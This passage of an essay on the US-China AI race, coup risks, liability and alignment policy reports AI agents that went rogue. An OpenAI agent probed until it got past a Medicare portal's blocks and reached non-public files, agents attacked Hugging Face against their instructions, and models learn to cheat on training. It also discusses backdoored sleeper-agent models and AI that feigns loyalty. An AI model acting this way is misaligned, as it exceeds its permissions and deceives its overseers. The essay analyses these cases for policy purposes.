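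Bauschard says Amodei contradicts himself in the essay by warning that AI may escape human control when he discusses safety, but treating it as an obedient weapon of the state that owns it when he discusses China. This is not quite fair, because Amodei considers both that China might lose control of AI and that it might keep it. His contrast between the two countries is the weak point. He admits in the same essay that incidents like the one at OpenAI have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, so it is hard to see why American companies deserve credit for carefully preventing the risks that Chinese ones would run. And if a Chinese developer did lose control of an AI, being ahead would protect Americans only if their own AI could stop it.

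Bauschard also asks what a lead consists of. One country might have the best model while the other has more of the robots, factories and engineers needed to make things like drones. He cites FP Analytics' warning that Beijing might move against Taiwan or sabotage American laboratories if it believed American companies were close to AGI. This is the commitment problem Fearon described.

Other critics thought Amodei had conceded too much. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sided with Trump. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, lists reactions to the plan, from the claim that it is a marketing ploy ahead of Anthropic's sale of shares to the complaint that pacing is nowhere near enough and the work must stop entirely. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all expressed support.

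### How the two governments responded

Trump responded the next day at a golf tournament in Ireland. Asked whether the industry should slow down, he said that America was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI wins". He added that negative forces were bringing up things that would never happen. Common Dreams reports that on 14 September he described a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres and said that only China was rejoicing over it. Vice President Vance called the companies' request for regulation a Trojan horse, a term Grace had used for the AI itself.

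Trump's slogan that whoever wins AI wins assumes that the winner can control it, which is the point in dispute. He responded that the dangers were imaginary and that the only control AI needed was a strong, smart president with a high IQ, which he said America had.

Beijing also dismissed Amodei's plan, calling it a Cold War script. The state-run Global Times, which Alberto quotes, saw it as an attempt to preserve American hegemony and shut China out of the governance of AI. That response was predictable, since Amodei's essay asked China to recognize a shared danger while urging Washington to deny it chips. Amodei could reply that a shortage of chips would give China more reason to agree to a slower pace, but it would also give China more reason to doubt that the danger was the real motive.

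The two governments agreed to hold a dialogue anyway, as Berkowitz (2026) reported on 26 September in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November. The two countries also agreed on a channel for warning each other about AI incidents, which Stan (2026) described in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. Within days, a group of heads of state jointly called for control of the most advanced models.

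By November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was describing the dialogue in terms that people who fear extinction might have used. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes him as expecting the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". But in Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, he also says the countries should have no illusions about their differences.

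Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Bessent said they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions and that AI should not take major military action on its own. China's official news agency said Xi had urged both countries to ensure that AI "remains under human control". Bessent also said America would restrict sales of advanced chips to China.

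Both governments have thus accepted part of the argument. They agree that AI could cause accidents that neither wants, and that they should be able to warn each other. But neither has agreed to build anything more slowly, and a warning channel is useful even to countries that intend to keep racing. The name of the dialogue shows little, because Trump's officials use "superintelligence" for AI of any kind. IFP, a Washington think tank, suggests also using the talks to prepare ways of verifying an agreement, which the two sides would need if they ever decided to slow down. Vashistha (2026), in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race*, complains that the rest of the world has little say in this, although an AI that escaped control would threaten every country.

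Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, paid for the newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America must win "the AI War". But in late November he warned that superintelligence is arriving and that people could lose control of it, and said they should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow as Meta Chief Warns*. Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari responded by calling for a pause on advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

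### Whether the argument changes minds

Coxon's resignation and the attack on Hugging Face both preceded Amodei's essay, so it is hard to separate the effect of the argument from the effect of events. In principle, experiments could separate the two.

In 2018 Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe ran a survey experiment with 2,000 American adults, reported in *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019). Everyone read that an AI arms race with China was beginning. Some then read an argument for staying ahead, others an appeal to common humanity, and others a warning that the two countries might deploy military AI they did not fully understand or could not control. Those who read the warning agreed significantly more with cooperating with China than with investing more in military AI. But across the whole sample, people on average mildly agreed with both policies, and their answers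 to the two questions were almost uncorrelated. Like Amodei, many of them apparently saw no conflict between working with China and keeping ahead of it.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested a different worry in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three experiments, they showed 10,800 people headlines about AI's catastrophic dangers, its present harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe and no less concerned about present harms. In every group, people worried more about present harms than about catastrophe.

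These results suggest that warnings have some effect on people who haven't thought much about the subject. Neither experiment compared "the AI may win" with "nobody would be in control", so a campaigner can't learn from them which to use. Both measured opinions soon after people read a short text, and the first took place years before most people had used a chatbot. People with settled views seem harder to move. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, months of argument hardly brought the experts and the superforecasters any closer.

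Campaigners can point to signs of support. IFP reports that over 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 asking the American government to prepare to pace automated AI research through international coordination. After November's Senate elections, Tegmark's institute announced that "the pro-human movement is winning". The letter is better evidence because many of the signatories' jobs depend on the technology. Many other things affect an election, and the institute has a strong incentive to present the result as a win for its cause.

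### Alarmism, fatalism and self-interest

Some people who use the claim do exaggerate. Tegmark wrote that the world's leading experts agree that nobody can predict or control AGI, appealed to a "scientific consensus", and accused the commission of scientific fraud for suggesting otherwise. Experts' estimates vary too widely for there to be such a consensus, though even a 5% chance of human extinction would be alarming without one. In TIME, Grace described a survey of more than 550 researchers in which nearly half saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, which means that about half did not. She reported the survey accurately and used it to argue for care.

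Exaggeration can also backfire. After Hiroshima, American atomic scientists campaigned for international control of nuclear energy by describing in detail what a bomb would do to an American city. The historian Paul Boyer argued in *By the Bomb's Early Light* (1985) that they frightened people, but that the fear ended up helping those who wanted American nuclear superiority. The warning about AI could likewise help those who want national superiority in AI, if people remember that superintelligence is overwhelmingly powerful but forget that nobody may be able to control it.

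The charge of fatalism is that people who hear that the machines will win may conclude that nothing can be done. Some versions do invite this conclusion. Vinge thought competition made the machines unstoppable, and Garton Ash quotes Hinton as saying of humanity's prospects, "My intuition is, we're toast." Grace and Tegmark claim only that an AI may win if people keep racing, which gives people a reason to stop. Grace argues that rivals have hardly tried to coordinate, so it is too early to say that they can't. If anything, she could call it fatalistic to say that China will build AGI anyway.

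Fatalism is a more serious problem for the strongest version of the claim. If any superintelligence would kill everyone, and a few companies in one uncooperative country could build one, a treaty that nearly everyone obeyed would still fail. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this, so their proposal requires monitoring small clusters of chips and threatening force. A reader who believes the rest of their argument but considers such a treaty impossible is left with very little hope.

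Some critics say the claim serves AI companies because talk of extinction advertises their products by making them sound powerful. The historian Lee Vinsel coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that repeats a company's boasts as warnings, and the writer Cory Doctorow has often used it against talk of superintelligence. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, objects to technology "prophets" who present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can make it safe. Other critics say large companies want regulation that smaller competitors can't afford. Amodei acknowledges that people accuse Anthropic of hype and of trying to capture its regulators.

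The companies have had at least as much use for the opposite story, that a country can win the race. Transformer describes how they used competition with China to argue for looser regulation, export controls and military contracts. It quotes Samm Sacks of the think tank New America, who called it an open secret in Washington that attaching the word "China" to anything gets it done. The claim that only an AI would win, though, implies that nobody should build it, which is an awkward argument for a company selling AI. Tegmark, Aguirre and Yudkowsky work for nonprofits that ask for it not to be built. Their careers and funding depend on the danger, but that gives them no reason to want AI companies to prosper.

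Amodei's version is more open to suspicion. Alberto thinks two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, dominate the frontier and the others will struggle to catch up. An agreement to slow down together, with chips kept from China, could preserve that order. Anthropic's promise to admit outside evaluators is a real concession, but the slower pace depends on what its competitors and governments do. Amodei's rivals therefore have a reason to ask who would check the pace and who would gain from it, though none of this shows that he is insincere or wrong about the danger. Meta could gain too, because it is behind and would have more time to catch up if the leaders slowed down. Wang's change of mind is therefore no better proof of the danger than his advertisement was of the Chinese threat.

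## The objection that people, not AI, are the winners to worry about

If engineers learn to build a superintelligence that does exactly what its owner tells it, nearly everyone would have reason to fear the owner, even with no risk of a rogue AI. Some researchers think a small group of people with obedient AI is more likely to win the race than an AI is. Other critics object to calling AI a competitor at all, because doing so shifts blame away from the people who build, test and deploy it. Both objections still apply even if AI can act on its own.

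### Coups without soldiers

A dictator needs soldiers who will fire on a crowd and officials who will carry out his orders, and any of them may refuse, stall or warn his opponents. In August 1991 a group of Soviet officials detained Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. But the KGB's Alpha unit would not storm the parliament building where Boris Yeltsin was leading the resistance, and the coup collapsed in three days. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, many of the soldiers he sent to the parliament were slow to carry out their orders, and within hours lawmakers had got inside and voted to lift it.

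Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in a 2025 report on AI-enabled coups that AI could remove this check by doing the work of the people who might refuse. Suppose a coup needs 20 officers, and each has a 10% chance of refusing or informing on the others. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 go along is only about 12%. Twenty copies of one AI would probably all give the same answer, so the chance that they all go along might be close to 90%. The plotter could also question the AI in private beforehand and retrain it until it agreed, which is harder to do with human officers.

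Davidson and colleagues describe several ways this could happen. A head of state could insist that the government's AI systems obey him personally. An executive could have an AI trained to be secretly loyal to him and to behave normally until he needed it. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to plan, hack and design weapons against opponents who had nothing comparable. People attempting a coup wouldn't need a large force, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the army stayed in its barracks.

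There is some evidence that secret loyalty would work, though it sounds the most far-fetched of these. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when the prompt said the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when it said 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove the behaviour. Loyalty to a person is more complicated than a reaction to a date, so the experiment shows only that simple hidden behaviours can survive safety training.

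The LessWrong post *Extreme power concentration* gives an economic version of the argument. AI lets owners replace workers with capital, and because fewer people own capital than can work, power becomes concentrated among fewer people. Gradual disempowerment works in much the same way, except that someone may intend this concentration of power.

Kokotajlo, the lead author of AI 2027, thinks the companies could end up with this power even if nobody there is planning a coup. In a September post that CBS News quotes, he wrote that if they did manage to control superintelligence, they would have created "the most intense concentration of power in human history". In *The Few Dominating AI Could Wield Insane Concentration Of Power, Researcher Warns* (Burg and Jekielek, 2026), he says that whoever controlled an army of superintelligences could control the country "one way or another". One way might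 be to give widely used chatbots a political bias too slight to detect, though AI's owners would have little need to persuade anyone once it ran the economy and the army.

However, Kokotajlo doesn't think people are the likelier winners. In a July interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he ranked loss of control first among five dangers and concentration of power second. He considers loss of control more likely than not if the race continues.

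Whether people or AI are the greater worry depends mostly on how hard AI is to control. A president or chief executive starts with data centres, money, legal authority and staff who are used to obeying him, all of which a rogue AI would have to acquire without being stopped. We also know that people want power, as soldiers showed by seizing it in Mali, Burkina Faso, Niger and Gabon between 2020 and 2023, whereas the aims of future AI are largely guesswork. A human plotter could also manage with less capable AI, since a drone doesn't need much intelligence to fire on a crowd. But he needs the AI to obey him, and developers can't yet guarantee that. The harder someone expects alignment to be, the more their worry should shift from people to AI.

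### Whether companies or governments are the greater danger

Noahpinion's *What if a few AI companies end up with all the money* also describes a market that two companies dominate, though others could still catch up if progress slows. In February, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort* (Angelo, 2026) reported that Amodei, who runs one of the two, had said he was uncomfortable with how power in the industry had become concentrated almost overnight and by accident.

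By then, Anthropic had refused to sign a contract with the American military unless the Pentagon promised not to use its AI for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. According to Reason's *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us* (2026), the Pentagon labelled the company a threat to its supply chain, which would have forced firms such as Amazon, Google and Nvidia to cut ties with Anthropic, and the company sued. Emil Michael, a defence official, complained that the military depended on a single provider that wanted to impose its own policies in the middle of an operation.

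*The AI Balance of Power*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, cites this dispute as evidence that the balance of power between AI companies and the American state is unpredictable. The state looks stronger for now, since it could threaten to ruin a company that refused its demands. But Anthropic's refusal checked the government in the same way a soldier's refusal can, and a government with its own AI would not have needed a company's agreement. Michael also had a point, because voters can't remove the executives who set a company's conditions.

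Kokotajlo told Burg and Jekielek that handing the companies to the government would give the power to the president instead. Amodei agrees that one government could abuse AI as easily as one company, and would prefer some form of joint oversight by several democracies. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, which quotes him, objects that a democratic process would begin by deciding whether to build the technology at all.

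### Who broke into the Medicare portal

In June OpenAI asked one of its research agents to gather public information about spending on medicine. When Australia's Medicare statistics portal blocked its requests, the agent tried different approaches until it got in, and reached files that were not public. After the incident became known in September, OpenAI said its "models took actions we did not intend".

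The Irish Times' *Humans must always be responsible for AI* (2026) attributes the same events to OpenAI. On this account, blaming the AI is like blaming a bullet for a shooting, because OpenAI's staff chose the task, designed the limits on what the agent could do and failed to make those limits strong enough.

Several other commentators made the same complaint that autumn. Higgins (2026), in *There are no “rogue” AI agents*, argued that the word "rogue" excuses companies like OpenAI, since AI can't act independently and OpenAI did not appear to have forbidden these agents to break into outside servers. Galbraith (2026), in *If AI kills us, don't blame the machine*, wrote about companies that warn of dangers in their own products. The *Columbia Journalism Review* column *AI Can’t Really ‘Go Rogue’* (2026) advised reporters on how to avoid making machines sound more human than they are.

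Emily Bender, a linguist, and Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, have pressed this objection for years. In 2021 they and two co-authors called language models "stochastic parrots" because the models string likely words together without reference to meaning. When the Future of Life Institute called for a pause in AI development in March 2023, the four published a reply. They said that people who talk of powerful digital minds attribute agency to the wrong party and distract from what companies are already doing, such as exploiting workers and taking data. They wanted the law to hold builders responsible for what their products do.

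Their view that models understand nothing is disputed, but their view about responsibility doesn't depend on it. We hold the owner of a dangerous dog responsible without denying that the dog did the biting. The bullet is a poor comparison because a bullet doesn't try another route when it is blocked. To learn why the agent kept trying, investigators have to look at what it was doing as well as at what OpenAI did.

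Higgins's point about missing restrictions may be fair for the government databases, but not for Hugging Face, where many of the agents recognized that the attack was out of scope. The agents acted against their instructions, and OpenAI had also trained them, connected them and failed to watch them. These facts are compatible, but they suggest different remedies.

### Liability

If the AI itself commits the crime, there may be nobody to charge. Common Dreams' *If AI Commits a Crime, We Already Know Who to Charge* explains that the main American law against hacking applies to people who gain access intentionally or knowingly, and software is not a legal person. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that spread across the early internet and crashed thousands of computers. An appeals court upheld his conviction even though he had not meant to do any damage, because he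 had meant to get into computers without permission. OpenAI can say that it intended neither the damage nor the unauthorized access.

Civil law gives people less room to blame an AI. California bars anyone who develops or uses an AI from arguing in a civil case that it acted autonomously, though defendants can still dispute whether they caused the harm or could have foreseen it. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger after its website chatbot gave him wrong advice about a refund, rejecting the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

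An employer can be liable even for something it told an employee not to do. In 1862 an English court held a London bus company liable after its driver pulled across the road to obstruct a rival company's bus and overturned it. The company had given him written instructions not to race or obstruct other buses, but it was still liable because he had been competing for passengers, which was his job. OpenAI's agents were likewise trying to get good marks on tasks that OpenAI had given them, although an AI agent is not an employee and no court has settled whether the same rule applies.

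The legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin think courts can avoid the question of what an AI intended. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), they propose judging the people and companies that use AI by objective standards, such as whether they took reasonable care. The warnings that annoy Galbraith and Higgins may then count against the companies, because a developer that has publicly warned that its AI might escape will struggle to persuade a judge that nobody could have foreseen it.

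Liability works badly for the largest disasters, because the company may be too bankrupt to pay and the victims may not be alive to sue. Gabriel Weil, another law professor, suggests in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts award punitive damages when an AI causes a small harm that could easily have been a catastrophe. Under that approach, OpenAI might owe far more than the cost of cleaning up Hugging Face's computers. But someone has to bring the case, and courts usually want a plaintiff who has suffered some harm. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a nonprofit, sued OpenAI on 29 September to stop its models from entering other people's systems, though it is not aware of any attack on itself.

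Blaming people can also mean blaming the wrong person. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors brought no charges against Uber but charged the woman who was supposed to be watching the road, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a *moral crumple zone*, because she absorbs the blame as a car's bonnet absorbs a crash. An engineer who configured a faulty test could similarly take the blame while the executives who set the deadline escaped it.

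### Regulation and repair

A regulator who thinks of the developer as the actor will ask how the company limits its agents' internet access, who monitors them, and how quickly it reports incidents. One who thinks of the AI as the actor will ask what the model does when it meets an obstacle, and may want to restrict some kinds of training even if the company's security is excellent. A law would need to cover both sets of questions to catch a model that gets better at evading its monitors and to stop a company from neglecting security because its model had passed a test.

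OpenAI can fix the failures that the Irish Times describes by blocking connections and monitoring more closely. Those fixes would have prevented much of this year's damage, which is a strong practical argument for holding developers responsible. But Christiano, who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, argues that training itself produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat to get them. In his Hinton Lectures, published in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026), he warns that models punished for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. A company that sees only a security problem might improve its security without addressing the tendency to cheat.

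Like Cotra, Christiano compares the attack on Hugging Face to an attempted takeover, though he grants that the agents had no ambition to take over. The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* reasonably asks how far the incidents support the stronger claim that people will lose control. The incidents do show that today's safeguards can fail against agents that try hard, which matters whoever we blame.

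### A ruler who only thinks he is in charge

A coup could make an AI takeover easier, though people who worry about one sometimes argue as if those who worry about the other must be wrong. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Davidson and colleagues' report, *AI-enabled coups*, points out that plotters would have to trust their AI while it seized power for them, because they couldn't easily use other people to keep it under control. If the AI were misaligned, it could use that opportunity to take power for itself.

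Plotters also can't ask independent experts to examine an AI whose purpose they are hiding. They will be in a hurry and will prefer advisers who tell them the system is loyal. A misaligned AI would have a strong incentive to appear loyal until it controlled the army. The new dictator might then rule in name only, signing decrees without being able to change them.

The commenter concedes that AIs seizing a country and handing it to the people who asked for it would be good evidence that alignment was working. It would be little comfort to everyone else. The argument is most useful as a warning to would-be dictators, who have a selfish reason to doubt they could control the AI, although people who attempt coups are often overconfident.

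### Why obedience makes misuse easier

An AI that nobody can control is a poor tool for a coup, because the plotter can't rely on it to carry out a long plan. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) concludes that work on making AI follow instructions can also make it more dangerous if misused. The Anthropic researchers who developed *constitutional AI*, a method in which one AI grades another's answers against written principles, acknowledged that it would make harmful systems easier to train as well as helpful ones.

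Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a misaligned AI would take over half the time and an obedient one would lead to a human power grab a fifth of the time. If there is a 50% chance that the AI will be obedient, the risk of an AI takeover is 25% and the risk of a power grab is 10%. If better research raises the chance of obedience to 90%, the risks become 5% and 18%. The total risk falls from 35% to 23%, so the research is worth doing even though it nearly doubles the risk of a power grab. If obedient AI were more dangerous than misaligned AI, the same research would do more harm than good.

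Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung don't think alignment must increase misuse. Much depends on whom the AI serves. If it gave weight to everyone's interests, it wouldn't help one group oppress the rest. In practice, though, whoever can train the AI can usually retrain it, and a small amount of extra training can undo the safety training of today's models.

They also distinguish an AI that keeps the goals its owner has today from one that follows him when he changes his mind. A president might take office as a democrat and later decide to stay for life. The first kind of AI might stop helping him, while the second would continue. But the first would also keep its original goals if the developers had made a mistake in them, or if people's goals changed for good reasons. Many safety researchers therefore want AI to be *corrigible*, meaning that people can correct it, but this also lets a thief or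 a dictator change its goals.

The worst case would be an AI that follows instructions well enough to carry out a complicated crime but doesn't reliably refuse to. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung fear that current methods may produce such an AI, because customers pay for assistants that do what they ask, and users have repeatedly found ways around the refusals that companies train into these assistants.

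One possible answer is an AI that refuses to take part but doesn't fight back. It would be like a soldier who checks his commander's power by laying down his rifle and accepting arrest, rather than turning the rifle on his commander and starting a coup of his own. Anthropic takes roughly this approach in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. It asks Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic itself, seize power illegitimately, on the grounds that such seizures have always needed many people's cooperation. It also asks Claude not to resist correction or shutdown, and to act as a conscientious objector when it disagrees.

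An AI's refusal to help with a coup would help against a plotter who had to rent the AI. It would help much less against a company or government that controlled the training, because an AI that accepts correction will also accept being retrained to obey. The refusal is therefore a reliable safeguard only if people outside the organization would notice the retraining. The AI also has to tell a coup from a lawful emergency measure, and it may have only the plotter's account of what is happening.

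### Which policies help with both dangers

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call a measure a "uniform improvement" if it reduces the danger from either misaligned AI or human misuse without increasing the other. The ones they find are mainly legal and institutional, such as measures that slow the race, independent risk assessments, clearer liability and checks on who is buying access to AI. They expect laws to have more effect on misuse than on a sudden AI takeover, because a sufficiently powerful AI could ignore them, whereas people plotting to misuse AI still depend on access, money and other people. Technical work on making AI obedient more often reduces one danger while increasing the other.

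| Policy | Risk of AI takeover | Risk of human power grab |
|---|---|---|
| Slower development that several countries can verify | Lower | Lower, if nobody controls the monitoring alone |
| Outside inspection of how companies train AI | Lower | Lower |
| Liability for developers | Lower | Slightly lower, with little effect on governments |
| Training AI to follow its owner more reliably | Lower | Higher |
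| Training AI to refuse illegal orders | Higher if it also resists correction | Lower |
| Publishing model weights | Probably higher | Lower for a monopolist, higher for small groups |
| A single national project | Uncertain | Higher |

Outside inspection is one of the more promising safeguards because a secret loyalty to an executive and a hidden aim of the AI's own would leave similar traces. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could study the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only question the model, failed. Evaluators therefore need much more access than a customer has. The accord that Trump and several AI companies signed in late September provides for external auditors, but it is voluntary. It also has each company's own board review the auditors' reports,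 which is a weak check on a chief executive who controls the board.

*AI 2040*, a plan from Kokotajlo's team at the AI Futures Project, goes much further and imagines the United States and China delaying superintelligence until 2040. The two countries would make companies publish how they train their models, so that anyone could look for hidden biases and companies in several countries could catch up with the leaders. Publishing this without a slowdown would probably help more developers race. The plan also lets each country destroy the other's new data centres if the agreement fails, so that neither could use them to race ahead.

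The team gives its plan, or something like it, only a 5% to 20% chance of happening, and Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at about 15% even if it does. He told 80,000 Hours that openness wouldn't be enough to stop a president who was determined to become a dictator. Some of the tools could even help a dictator. The team expects reliable lie detectors by the mid-2030s, which voters might use on politicians or a ruler might use to find whistleblowers. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* ranks the problem among the world's most pressing, but advises most people not to work on it directly yet because badly executed plans could backfire.

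Publishing a model's weights is different from publishing how a company trained it. Releasing the weights prevents a monopoly on that model and lets independent researchers study it, but nobody can recall the copies or stop people from removing their safety training. CFG's *Advanced AI* accepts this tradeoff if society also builds strong defences against misuse. Accepting it is reasonable for models that can do limited damage, but much less reasonable for one that could help a small group make a pathogen.

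A single national project would merge the leading American companies' work under government control. It would end the race among them, and might let them share safety research and guard their models better. In 2024, Hadshar and Davidson, with colleagues at the research organization Forethought, judged that such a project would probably do more harm than good. They were unsure whether it would slow the overall race, since China might respond with a bigger project, and they said a single project would be a more tempting target for spies. They were more confident that it would concentrate power, because no rival company could expose an abuse or offer the courts and Congress an equally capable AI.
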